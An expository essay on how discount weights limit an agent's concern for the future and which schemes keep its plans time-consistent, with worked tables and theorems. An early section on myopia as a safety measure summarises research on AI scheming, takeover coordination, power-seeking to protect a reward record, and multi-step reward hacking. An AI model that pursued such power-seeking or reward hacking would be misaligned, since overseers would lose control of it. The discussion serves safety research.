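# Fixed deadlines, receding horizons and discounting: which limits on an agent's concern for the future keep its plans consistent

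## Ways to limit how far ahead an agent cares

Discounting means weighting rewards by when they arrive, usually so that later ones count for less. Economists use it to describe how people save, borrow and put things off, and computer scientists use it to build agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of rewards. The weights determine how far ahead an agent cares, and they can limit this in several ways. The agent can count all rewards up to a set date and none afterwards. It can count only the rewards within a fixed number of steps from now, whatever the date. Or it can give every future reward some weight, but less the longer the delay.

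These schemes differ in how strictly they limit concern for the future and in whether they lead an agent to abandon its own plans. The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that a consumer who is free to reconsider will generally abandon the plan that looked best at the outset, even if all the expectations behind it come true.

### An agent, its rewards and its plans

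*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent that acts in numbered steps. At each step the agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. A plan, or policy, specifies an action for every history the agent could encounter. Each plan leads to a stream of rewards (an expected stream, if chance plays a part), and the agent picks the plan whose stream it ranks highest.

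The obvious way to rank plans is to add up their rewards, which works for an agent with a known lifespan but can fail badly for one without. Hutter imagines an agent that can take l days of holiday after working √l days in a row, where only the holidays bring reward. With 110 days to live, it works for ten and rests for a hundred. With a longer life it works longer first, because the length of the holiday is the square of the number of days worked. If its lifespan is unlimited, it never stops working and so never receives any reward.

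The usual remedy is a weighted sum, the discounted utility model that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937. An agent deciding at time k values a plan at

V(k) = d(k,k)·r(k) + d(k,k+1)·r(k+1) + d(k,k+2)·r(k+2) + …

Here r(t) is the plan's reward at time t, and the discount weight d(k,t) is how much an agent deciding at time k counts a reward arriving at time t. In Samuelson's version, the weight depends only on the delay, t − k. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) lets it depend on k and t separately, partly because how far ahead people plan changes with age. Children plan a few months ahead, while adults think about retirement.

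Multiplying all the weights that an agent uses at time k by the same positive number multiplies every plan's value by that number, so the ranking of plans stays the same. The ranking therefore depends only on the ratios between the weights.

### Why a designer might want a limit

Lattimore and Hutter note that explicit weights let whoever controls an agent adjust its myopia, or short-sightedness about time. Myopia is attractive for AI safety because it can make an agent reject plans whose benefits come late. Suppose an agent loses one unit of reward in each of the next ten steps of a plan and gains 1,000 units at step 50. An agent that weights all steps equally values the plan at 990. An agent that counts only the next 20 steps values it at −10 and rejects it. In many of the plans that worry safety researchers, the agent likewise spends effort now on acquiring resources or influence, or on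 appearing trustworthy, and benefits much later.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but always plans only N steps ahead. It never develops a new capability if the benefits would take more than N steps to outweigh the effort, which makes its behaviour easier for overseers to interpret. Mistakes in its reward function about the far future have no immediate effect on safety. In an outright fight with the agent, people could exploit its short planning horizon.

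*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes a different design, in which the agent works in episodes inside a closed room and maximises only the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode. The agent's rewards for that episode would therefore be final before it could gain any power outside, so the power would be useless to it.

The same reasoning applies to cooperation between AI systems. According to *Scheming AIs* (2023), a system that wants only the reward from an episode shorter than six months has no incentive to support a takeover that would take more than six months. It might even earn more reward by reporting other systems that were planning one.

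These methods work only if the limit actually bounds what the agent cares about. *Scheming AIs* describes a model that wants the recorded value of its reward never to change. Even if the episode lasts an hour, the model has a reason to protect that database entry indefinitely, and power would help it do so. Developers who revise old rewards could create this motive by accident.

Even when an agent's concern for the future really is limited, its actions can have effects beyond that limit. *MONA* (2025), which studies short-sighted training as a remedy for reward hacking (collecting reward in ways the designer did not intend), points out that an agent looking M steps ahead can still carry out a hack longer than M steps. To do so, it must first take the opening steps because they happen to bring short-term reward, which leaves the rest of the hack within M steps. The paper considers this much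 less dangerous than a deliberate search for such strategies, which seems right as long as harmful long strategies rarely begin with steps that bring quick reward.

Limiting an agent's planning horizon also has drawbacks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes a limited horizon among its safety measures, but warns that a naive version could leave an agent incapable of the long-term planning that many uses require. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a very powerful AI with a long horizon as a settled autocrat, which restrains itself because hurting its subjects reduces what it can get from them later. In this model, short-term preferences remove that restraint and encourage the AI to seize resources in especially harmful ways. This argument applies to a system already strong enough to take what it wants, while the case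 for myopia is mostly that a myopic system would not set out to become that strong. A designer who is confident of that has less reason to fear such seizures.

### Four schemes as tables of weights

Any scheme's weights can be written as a table with a row for each time k when the agent decides and a column for each time t when a reward might arrive. A dash marks a reward already past. The numbers here are much smaller than a real agent would use, to make the patterns easy to see.

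**Fixed deadline.** The weight is 1 for every reward up to a date m and 0 after it, whenever the agent decides. With m = 4:

| | t=1 | t=2 | t=3 | t=4 | t=5 | t=6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k=1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| k=2 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| k=3 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| k=4 | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent in the closed room has a deadline of this sort for each episode.

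**Receding horizon.** The weight is 1 if t − k is less than H and 0 otherwise, so the agent always counts H steps, starting with the present one. With H = 3:

| | t=1 | t=2 | t=3 | t=4 | t=5 | t=6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k=1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k=2 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| k=3 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| k=4 | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Chess programs often work this way. They search a certain number of moves ahead, make one move, and search to the same depth again.

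**Exponential discounting.** The weight is γ^(t−k), where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so each further step of delay multiplies it by γ. With γ = 1/2:

| | t=1 | t=2 | t=3 | t=4 | t=5 | t=6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k=1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| k=2 | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| k=3 | – | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| k=4 | – | – | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

One justification is that an agent should weight the future this way if it has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step and does not care what happens after its death.

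**Hyperbolic discounting.** The weight is 1/(1 + κ(t−k)), where a smaller κ makes the agent more far-sighted. With κ = 1:

| | t=1 | t=2 | t=3 | t=4 | t=5 | t=6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k=1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| k=2 | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| k=3 | – | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| k=4 | – | – | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Economists often use the hyperbolic curve to model people. Like the exponential curve with γ = 1/2, it falls from 1 to 1/2 in the first step, but after that it falls more slowly. After 99 steps the hyperbolic weight is still 1/100, while the exponential weight is below 10⁻²⁹.

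### Sliding and anchored weights

In the last three tables, each row repeats the row above it, moved one place to the right. These weights are sliding, meaning that they depend only on the delay from the present and so move forward with the agent. The economist Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, uses the term "stopwatch time", as though the agent started a stopwatch at each decision and measured every delay with it. The weights for the fixed deadline do not slide, because the date stays the same as the agent approaches it. The first row of that table therefore begins with four ones and the last row with only one.

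Under the fixed deadline, the weights stay the same down each column. A reward at t = 4 has weight 1 whenever the agent decides, and a reward at t = 5 has weight 0. These weights are anchored, meaning that they belong to dates and the relative importance of two dates never changes.

Exponential weights are anchored too, although this is a little harder to see in the table. From t = 2 onwards, every entry in the second row is twice the entry above it, and the same holds for each later pair of rows. Multiplying every weight by the same factor changes no choice, so all four rows rank future plans identically. Lattimore and Hutter write the exponential weight as γ^t, without k, which makes the anchoring clear.

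The hyperbolic table fails this test. From the first row to the second, the weight doubles at t = 2, but grows by a half at t = 3 and by a third at t = 4. The receding horizon fails it more abruptly, because the weight on the reward at t = 4 goes from 0 to 1, and multiplying 0 by any factor still gives 0.

Strotz illustrated the distinction with a glass of champagne he might drink next 26 September, his birthday. The weight he gives to drinking it will probably rise as the day approaches if it depends on how far away the day is, but will stay the same if it depends only on the day being his birthday.

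### How tight the bound is

Two of the schemes have a cutoff beyond which rewards have no weight. In the other two, the weight never reaches zero, so comparing all four requires a measure that works without a cutoff. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) provides one, the effective horizon, which is the number of steps, counted from the present, that contain half of the total weight the agent gives to present and future rewards.

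With a fixed deadline, an agent's effective horizon is half the time remaining. If the deadline is step 100, the effective horizon is 50 steps at the start and 5 steps at step 91. With a receding horizon of H steps, it is always about H/2. With exponential discounting, it is also constant, at ln 2 / ln(1/γ), which rounds up to 14 steps for γ = 0.95 and 69 for γ = 0.99.

Hyperbolic weights have no effective horizon in this sense. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so more weight lies beyond any step than before it, and there is no halfway point. Lattimore and Hutter mention a variant that raises the weight to a power β slightly above 1, which makes the total finite. The resulting limit on concern can still be very loose. With κ = 1 and β = 1.1, the halfway point is about 580 steps away, even though a reward only ten steps away has already lost more than nine-tenths of its weight.

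How long the horizon should be depends on the task. Hutter observes that five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but far too few for chess, and that for any horizon some task needs a longer one. The horizon can also grow as the agent ages. If a reward at time t has weight 1/(t(t+1)) no matter when the agent decides, the effective horizon equals the agent's age, so it is ten steps at step 10 and a thousand at step 1,000. Hutter finds this roughly true of people, who at the age of k years seldom plan more than the next k years. Although these weights are anchored, the horizon grows without limit. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives a condition that rules this out. If anchored weights fall faster than a geometric (that is, exponential) sequence, the effective horizon stays below a fixed limit for the agent's whole life.

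### Whether successive selves agree

A tight limit on how far ahead an agent cares does not by itself keep its plans consistent. Lattimore and Hutter cite a familiar example in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011). Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, many people choose the $110. Thirty days later, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, they take the $100. They change their choice even though the sums and dates are the same and they have learned nothing new.

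The person today and the person in a month can be thought of as two selves who each have a say. An agent is time-consistent if its successive selves rank the available plans alike, so that a plan that is best now is still best when the time comes to carry it out, provided that nothing new has come to light. Roughly, anchoring makes the selves agree. Halevy treats time consistency as a separate property from sliding, and an agent can have either without the other.

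How tightly a scheme limits an agent's concern for the future is separate from whether the agent's plans stay consistent over time. A fixed deadline and a receding horizon both make the agent ignore everything past a cutoff, but only the fixed deadline keeps its plans consistent. Exponential discounting also keeps them consistent, though the weight it gives to the future never reaches zero. Hyperbolic discounting limits concern only loosely and allows plans to become inconsistent.

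A receding horizon can make an agent abandon its plan even though the cutoff is sharp. Suppose H = 3, and the agent can either collect one unit of reward at step 3 or pass it up and collect two units at step 4. At step 1, the agent gives step 4 no weight, so it plans to take the single unit. At step 2, the horizon includes step 4, so the agent plans to wait for the two units instead.

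## Which weights keep plans consistent

The agent in that example changes its plan because the relative weight of steps 3 and 4 shifts from one decision to the next. Plans are guaranteed to stay consistent only if the relative weights of steps never shift in this way. Strotz proved this in 1955 for weights that depend on delay, and Lattimore and Hutter proved it in 2011 for weights of any kind.

### Strotz's result

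Strotz imagined a consumer with a fixed stock of goods to use up by a certain date. On any one day, each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, and the weight on a day's utility depends on how far away the day is. The best plan spreads the stock so that one more unit would add the same weighted utility on every day. Otherwise the consumer could gain by moving a unit from one day to another.

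When the consumer reconsiders later, the remaining days are all closer and their weights have changed. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, the best plan divides consumption in proportion to the weights. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, a consumer with 110 units plans to use 60, 30 and 20 on three successive days. On the second day 50 units are left, but the weights for the two remaining days are now 1 and 1/2, so the consumer switches to about 33 and 17. With exponential weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, a consumer with 70 units plans to use 40, 20 and 10. On the second day 30 units are left and the weights are 1 and 1/2, so the consumer still chooses 20 and 10.

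Strotz proved that exponential weights are the only delay-based weights under which a person who reconsiders a plan will always confirm it, and he called this the harmony case. He explained that someone dividing consumption between 1957 and 1958 will make the same decision in 1956 and in 1957 if the relative importance of the two years has not changed.

Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, points out that Strotz's result requires only the part of the weight that depends on delay to be exponential. Economists often take the result to mean that only a constant discount rate is consistent. But Strotz also let utility depend on the calendar date, as with champagne on a birthday, and did not restrict how. The part of the weight that depends on the date can therefore have any shape. It can even cancel out the exponential part, so the overall weights need not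 look exponential.

### The general condition

Lattimore and Hutter count a scheme as time-consistent only if the agent's selves agree on the best plans in every environment. They proved that this holds exactly when, for each decision time k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

d(k,t) = α(k) × d(1,t) for every t from k onwards.

In the tables of weights, this means that every row is a multiple of the part of the first row that lies above it.

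The condition is sufficient. At time k, no plan can change the rewards before k. If the condition holds, the self at time k weights every remaining reward α(k) times as heavily as the self at time 1 does, and multiplying all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of plans.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose it fails for some k. Perhaps some date t has positive weight for one of the two selves and zero for the other. Let the agent choose, at time k, between a reward of 1 at t and no reward. One self prefers the reward and the other is indifferent, so they disagree about which plans are best.

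If there is no such date, there must be two dates t1 and t2, with positive weights for both selves, whose weights have one ratio at time 1 and another at time k. Let the agent choose, at time k, between a reward r at t1 and a reward of 1 at the later date t2. The self at time j prefers the earlier reward if

r × d(j,t1) > d(j,t2), or equivalently r > d(j,t2)/d(j,t1).

Each self therefore has a threshold for r, and the two thresholds differ. Set r halfway between them. One self then prefers the earlier reward and the other prefers to wait, so the scheme is not consistent. (If r comes out above 1, dividing both rewards by r brings them back into the range from 0 to 1 that the theorem assumes, and changes neither preference.)

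An agent with hyperbolic weights and κ = 1 can have a reward of 5/8 at step 3 or a reward of 1 at step 4. At step 1, the weights on those steps are 1/3 and 1/4, so the threshold is 3/4 and the agent plans to wait for the 1. At step 3, the weights are 1 and 1/2, so the threshold is 1/2 and the agent takes the 5/8 instead. An exponential agent with γ = 1/2 has a threshold of 1/2 at both times, so it plans at step 1 to take the 5/8 and does so at step 3.

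In their 2011 proof, Lattimore and Hutter instead picked two rewards that the first self values equally. A consistent agent's later selves must then value them equally too, which is possible only if their weights have the same ratio as the first self's.

Under this definition, an agent's plans are inconsistent even if it is merely indifferent at one step between options that it ranks at another. An agent that counts only the present step is therefore inconsistent, because at step 1 it is indifferent to everything at step 2, but at step 2 it is not. Whatever it does at step 2, though, it loses nothing by its step 1 weights, so a designer who wants a completely short-sighted agent need not worry much about this kind of inconsistency.

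### Which weights meet the condition

For sliding weights, the condition leads straight back to Strotz's answer. Let w(n) be the weight on a reward n steps away. At step 2, a reward at time t is t − 2 steps away, and at step 1 it was t − 1 steps away, so the condition requires

w(t−2) = α(2) × w(t−1).

Each extra step of delay therefore divides the weight by the same number, α(2). If w(0) = 1, then w(n) = γ^n, where γ = 1/α(2). This is exponential discounting, or no discounting if γ = 1.

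Anchored weights can have any shape, because the condition holds with α(k) = 1 whenever every row is a copy of the first. Lattimore and Hutter note that copying the first row produces every consistent scheme, apart from rescaling. The fixed deadline is one example. Another is power discounting, which uses weights t^(−β) with β above 1, so the distance the agent looks ahead grows in proportion to its age. Lattimore and Hutter find power discounting attractive because the agent stays consistent without having to choose a horizon in advance.

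Even hyperbolic weights can be consistent. Drouhin gives the example of a weight equal to the date of the decision divided by the date of the reward, or k/t in the notation used here:

| | t=1 | t=2 | t=3 | t=4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k=1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| k=2 | – | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| k=3 | – | – | 1 | 3/4 |

The first row is the same as in the hyperbolic table with κ = 1, but each later row is a multiple of the first, so this agent never changes its plans. Since k/t equals 1/(1 + (t−k)/k), its weights at every step k are hyperbolic with κ = 1/k. The agent becomes more patient with age at exactly the rate that keeps the relative weight of any two dates constant.

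### Discount rates that vary

Many accounts blame inconsistency on a discount rate that changes over time. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that this is a mistake and that what matters is whether the rates belong to dates or to delays. (He uses "exponential" for any scheme whose rates belong to dates, even if they vary.)

His example is a father planning in 2008 for his eight-year-old daughter. The father discounts her consumption at 10% a year until 2015 and at 5% a year from then until 2025, because he expects her to become more patient. His plans are consistent even though the rate varies, because he applies the same rate to a given year whenever he plans. In both 2008 and 2014, he applies 5% to the year from 2015 to 2016.

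His plans would be inconsistent if, at every date, he discounted the next seven years at 10% a year and the ten after that at 5%. Suppose he can give her 100 units of consumption in 2016 or 107 in 2017. In 2008, the year between those dates falls in the 5% band, so the 107 units are worth about 102 units in 2016 and he plans to wait. By 2014, the year from 2016 to 2017 falls in the 10% band, so the 107 units are worth only about 97 and he chooses the 100.

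Governments use both constant and declining rates. According to *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility* (Webb, 2026), US agencies discount the benefits of public projects at a constant 2% a year. The UK uses 3.5% for delays of up to 30 years, 3% for delays of 31 to 75 years and 2.5% beyond that. Because the UK rate depends on the delay, the preferred option can change as time passes. At 3%, a benefit of £103.2 million in 41 years is worth slightly more than one of £100 million in 40 years. Fifteen years later, the year between them falls in the 3.5% band, and the earlier benefit is worth slightly more. The Treasury could keep its declining rates and avoid this reversal by attaching them to calendar years instead of to delays.

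An agent that discounts exponentially at every decision can also be inconsistent, if its discount factor γ(k) depends on the step k at which it decides. Suppose it uses γ = 0.5 at step 1 but has become more patient by step 3 and uses γ = 0.9. It can have a reward of 0.7 at step 3 or 1 at step 4. At step 1 it plans to take the 0.7, because it values a reward at step 4 half as much as the same reward at step 3, and 0.5 is less than 0.7. At step 3 it prefers to wait, because 0.9 is more than 0.7. By the general condition, any such change in γ makes the agent inconsistent in some environment, whether it grows more patient or less. The same would happen to an AI system whose developers raised its γ in stages.

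The father's rate also changes, but it depends on the date of the consumption, so in 2008 he already discounts 2014 consumption at the rate he will use in 2014. The agent's rate depends on the date of the decision, so it used a different rate when it made its earlier plans.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

At each step, the agent with the changing γ looks like a textbook exponential discounter. To find its inconsistency, an observer would have to ask it the same question at two different times. Halevy did this with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. In the main experiment he asked them three questions:

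- In week 0, the near question: $100 now, or another sum a week later?
- In week 0, the distant question: $100 in four weeks, or another sum in five weeks?
- In week 4, the repeat question: $100 now, or another sum a week later?

The other sum ranged from $99 to $110, and he recorded where each student switched from taking the $100 to waiting. Comparing the three answers separates three properties that economists often run together:

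| Property | What changes between the questions | Questions that get the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | The dates of both rewards | Near and distant |
| Time invariance | The dates of both rewards and of the decision | Near and repeat |
| Time consistency | The date of the decision only | Distant and repeat |

If any two pairs of answers match, all three answers are equal, so the third pair matches too. Halevy's proof that any two of the properties imply the third has this form. An agent can therefore have all three properties, only one, or none, but not exactly two.

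When agents add up weighted rewards, each property corresponds to a pattern in the table of weights. A stationary agent has exponential weights in every row, though γ may differ between rows. A time-invariant agent has sliding weights, and a time-consistent agent has anchored ones. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced stationarity in 1960, was aware of the distinction. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) quotes a later paper in which he and his colleagues say that their postulates concern "only one ordering, namely that guiding decisions to be taken in the present".

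| Scheme | Weight d(k,t) | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Exponential | γ^(t−k) | yes | yes | yes |
| Exponential, rate changing with age | γ(k)^(t−k) | yes | no | no |
| Receding horizon | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | no | yes | no |
| Hyperbolic, constant κ | 1/(1 + κ(t−k)) | no | yes | no |
| Varying rates set by delay | product of yearly factors | no | yes | no |
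| Fixed deadline | 1 if t ≤ m, otherwise 0 | no | no | yes |
| Power | t^(−β) | no | no | yes |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1/k | k/t | no | no | yes |
| Varying rates set by date | product of yearly factors | no | no | yes |
| Hyperbolic, κ halving at each step | 1/(1 + κ(k)(t−k)) | no | no | no |

Most research on inconsistency has assumed time invariance without testing it. Under that assumption, an experimenter can infer that a person is inconsistent if they answer the near and distant questions differently. Halevy's results cast doubt on this inference. Of the 117 students in his main analysis, 41 had all three properties, 25 were only stationary, 15 were only time-consistent, 12 were only time-invariant and 24 had none. So 25 of the 61 inconsistent students would have looked consistent in an experiment held on a single day. Only three students fitted the pattern that hyperbolic discounting predicts,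 which is time invariance with extra impatience for immediate money.

The exact counts depend on treating a one-dollar difference as real, but ignoring such differences doesn't change the general picture. A more serious problem is that some students may have been short of cash in one of the two weeks. Of the 25 who always took the immediate $100 in the near or the repeat question, only four gave time-invariant answers. An unexpected shortage of cash is new information, and changing a plan because of it is not inconsistent in the strict sense.

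Halevy also suggests why some students might be consistent without being stationary. A student may expect to miss more classes, and so more payments, towards the end of term. That risk is tied to particular calendar weeks, so it works like an anchored weight.

#### Groups with different discount rates

Confusing these properties can lead to wrong conclusions about groups. Millner and Heal argue that a group whose members discount at different rates can be consistent without one member dictating, provided the group's preferences don't have to be time-invariant. Several economists had argued that such a group needs a dictator to be consistent.

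Suppose two people discount exponentially, one with γ = 0.9 and the other with γ = 0.5, and the group uses the plain average of their weights. The group's weights for delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps are then 1, 0.7 and 0.53. If the group can have either a reward of 0.73 one step from now or a reward of 1 two steps from now, it plans to wait for the larger reward, because 0.53 is more than 0.73 × 0.7, or about 0.51. One step later, it takes the 0.73 instead, because the larger reward is still a step away and is worth only 0.7.

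The group can avoid this by giving the patient member more say as time passes. Under Millner and Heal's formula, each member's share is proportional to their starting share multiplied by γ once for each step that has passed. The patient member's share rises from 50% to 64% after one step and 76% after two. At 64%, the group values a reward one step away at about 0.76, so it waits as planned. The group would make the same choices if it always gave equal say to each member's lifetime utility, discounted from the start, so the patient member's rising share need not be favouritism.

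#### An objection about context

In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that time invariance is a stronger assumption than it sounds. He describes someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but not one every day. This person had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and will certainly have some in nine days, so they may want wine today but not in ten days. Their tastes never change and their preferences are consistent, but those preferences are neither stationary nor time-invariant, because the value of a glass depends on what they drink on the days around it. Schwarz concludes that Halevy's result tacitly assumes that the value of a good at one time does not depend on what comes before and after.

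The objection has less force for rewards than for goods. Lattimore and Hutter let each reward depend on everything that has happened before it. In their example, a diner prefers pizza to Chinese food but dislikes eating the same thing twice in a row. Pizza therefore brings a reward of 1 after Chinese food and less after pizza. The wine drinker's rewards can work the same way. The weights then apply to how much the person enjoys each day, however that enjoyment comes about.

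### When weights are nearly consistent

Real agents seldom meet the condition exactly. Computers round numbers, for instance, so even an exponential agent's weights may shift slightly from step to step. Lattimore and Hutter proved that small shifts cause only small losses.

They consider a naive agent, which at every step does whatever looks best at that moment and takes for granted that its later selves will carry out the rest of the plan. Its regret is the value of the first self's best plan minus the value of what the agent actually does, both calculated with the first self's weights. The distance between the weights at steps k and k+1 is the sum of their differences over all dates that are still to come:

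Δ(k,k+1) = |d(k,k+1) − d(k+1,k+1)| + |d(k,k+2) − d(k+1,k+2)| + …

Let T be the first step from which no plan could earn more than ε by the first self's weights. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

regret ≤ ε + Δ(1,2) + Δ(2,3) + … + Δ(T−1,T).

The proof compares neighbouring selves. Each self's shortfall is how much worse the agent's actual behaviour is than that self's best plan, by that self's weights. The second self's plan is at least as good as the first self's by the second self's weights. The first self's shortfall can therefore exceed the second's only because their weights differ, and since no reward is above 1, the excess is at most Δ(1,2). The same holds for each later pair of neighbouring selves up to T. What happens after T can add at most ε to the first self's shortfall.

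An agent with γ = 0.99 might have weights that shift by a total of one millionth at each step because of rounding. With ε = 0.01, T is 917 and the agent's regret is at most about 0.011, compared with the roughly 99 it could earn at most. The theorem also covers an agent that cuts off its calculations at a fixed depth.

Multiplying a row by a constant doesn't change the agent's choices, but it can change the bound, so the rows should be rescaled to bring them as close together as possible before applying the bound. For example, if an exponential agent's weights are written as γ^(t−k), each row differs from the next by a total of exactly 1, and the bound grows by 1 at every step even though the agent has no regret. Writing the weights as γ^t makes every distance zero.

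#### How large the loss can be

Lattimore and Hutter also constructed a case in which the regret almost reaches the bound. Each self gives full weight to later rewards up to step 11 but none to the present step's reward. The agent can start collecting at step 2 or any later step, and from then on it gets a reward at every step. Each reward is 0.99 if it starts at step 2 and 0.9999 if it starts at step 3, and every further delay adds a little more.

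The first self wants to start at step 2, which would bring ten rewards of 0.99, or 9.9 in total. But the self at step 2 does not count the reward for that step, so by its own weights it loses nothing by waiting, and waiting makes each later reward slightly larger. It puts off the start, and each later self does so for the same reason. The agent's last chance comes at step 11, but it then cares only slightly about step 12 and not at all about the present, so it pursues a tiny reward at step 12 that the first self does not count. The regret is the full 9.9, and the bound is 10.02.

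Making the increments smaller brings the two figures as close together as one likes, so in general no one can prove a much better bound from the summed distances alone. But the example combines extreme weights with an environment designed to exploit them, so it is weak evidence of how much an inconsistent agent will usually lose. The 2011 version of the theorem had an extra term in the bound, and its example left a wider gap.

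Measuring regret with the first self's weights is also a choice. Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", and the selves at steps 2 to 10, using their own weights, would each calculate a different loss.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems apply to agents that add up weighted rewards. The rewards can depend on the past, so this includes agents that form habits or get bored. But the weight for each pair of decision time and reward time must be set in advance. The theorems do not cover an agent whose weights depend on its experiences, because its present actions could change its future weights.

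The rewards must also stay the same, because an agent that comes to value different things may abandon its plans even if its weights are exponential. Webb separates the effects of changing values from those of discounting by studying institutions that keep one discount schedule while their officials, and those officials' tastes, change. A constant discount rate then still guarantees that successive officials agree on which of two periods counts for more, even if they disagree about what would be an improvement.

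Learning does not count as a change of plan, because a plan covers every possible history and an agent that acts on a discovery may be doing what it planned to do in that event. Drouhin instead removes uncertainty from his model, so any change of plan must come from the preferences. He models a consumer who saves at a fixed interest rate in continuous time, and finds essentially the same condition, that the weight must be the product of one factor that depends on the decision date and another that depends on the consumption date. He credits an earlier version of this result to a 1976 paper by the economist Burness, which attracted little notice.

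Consistency here means consistency in every environment. An agent that fails the condition would change its plan when facing some choice, but it may never face that choice. For example, a hyperbolic agent never reverses itself if its actions affect only the present step.

Finally, a best plan has to exist. Lattimore and Hutter guarantee this by assuming that there are finitely many actions and observations, and that the most an agent could still earn after a given date shrinks to zero as that date gets later. If the weights have a finite sum, the assumption about late rewards holds in every environment. Hyperbolic weights do not have a finite sum, so for them the theorems cover only environments where late rewards shrink in this way. The assumption rules out cases like Hutter's undiscounted worker, who can always earn a longer holiday by working a little more.

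## Fixed deadlines: consistent plans and indifference to what follows

A fixed deadline avoids the trouble with Hutter's undiscounted worker, because it guarantees that a best plan exists. If an agent counts rewards only up to step m and has finitely many actions and observations, it can behave in only finitely many ways before then, so at least one of them is as good as any other. The agent also keeps to its plan, but it ignores everything after step m, however large the stakes.

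### Planning backwards from the last step

The number of possible plans grows so fast with m that an agent could seldom compare them one by one. Backward induction is much quicker. The agent starts with the last step and works out the best action in every situation it might then face. The expected reward of that action is the value of the situation. The agent then moves back one step, where the best action is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and value of the situation that follows. It repeats this until it reaches the present. If V(n,s) is the value of situation s with n steps left, then

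V(0,s) = 0

V(n,s) = the highest value, over all actions, of (expected reward now + expected value of V(n−1, next situation)).

The zero in the first line represents the deadline. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use the same recursion to calculate values for agents that are part of the environment they reason about, and chose a fixed lifetime because it keeps such agents consistent.

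Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car stuck in a queue. At each step the driver can stay in the queue, which moves up one place half the time, or overtake, which gains a place 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. The only reward is for reaching the exit before time runs out.

Suppose the car is one place from the exit. With one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 80% and staying with probability 50%, so the driver should overtake. With two steps left, staying first gives 50% + 50% × 80% = 90%, because the driver can still overtake at the last step. Overtaking first gives 80% + 10% × 80% = 88%, so the driver should stay. The best action in the same place therefore depends on the time left.

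An agent with a deadline therefore needs to know how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues found that designers of learning agents had largely overlooked this. An agent without this information treats the end of an episode as a random event that could happen at any moment. In one of their tests, with episodes of three steps, such an agent headed for the nearest goal even when it was too far away to reach. An agent that knew the remaining time stayed where it was in those cases and avoided the penalty for moving. Giving a standard learning algorithm the remaining time also improved its results on several simulated control tasks.

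Backward induction also works for several agents. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) restates a classical result for games that have a maximum length and in which every player sees the full state of play. Such a game always has an equilibrium in which each player's strategy depends only on the current state and the time left.

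At step k, the agent's effective horizon is half the time remaining, or (m−k+1)/2. The agent can therefore start its life far-sighted and end it completely myopic without changing its plans.

### Why the selves agree

With a fixed deadline, the weight on each step's reward doesn't depend on when the agent is planning, so the agent ranks ways of continuing the same way at every step. If some other plan offered more from step k onwards, then following the original plan up to k and switching would have given a higher total, and the agent would have chosen that at the start. Hutter states that the policy with the highest total reward also has the highest remaining reward at every later step, among all policies that share its history.

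The driver's behaviour changes near the end without any change of plan. With two steps left, the driver already intends to stay now and overtake at the next step if the queue has not moved.

When two plans are equally good, the selves agree only if they break the tie in the same way. Lattimore and Hutter allow any tie-breaking rule. The agent loses nothing, as measured by its own weights, whichever plan the rule selects.

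The agreement lasts through step m. From step m+1 on, every weight is zero, so the agent ranks all plans equally. Lattimore and Hutter require each self to give positive weight to at least one present or future reward, so their theory does not cover an agent past its deadline. Its behaviour then depends on how its designers built it.

### Waiting for the last moment

A consistent plan can still be odd. Hutter describes an agent that gets nothing while it waits and a single reward of (k−1)/k if it stops waiting at step k. The reward is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Because the reward always grows with waiting and the agent weights all steps up to the deadline equally, it does best by stopping at the deadline, step m.

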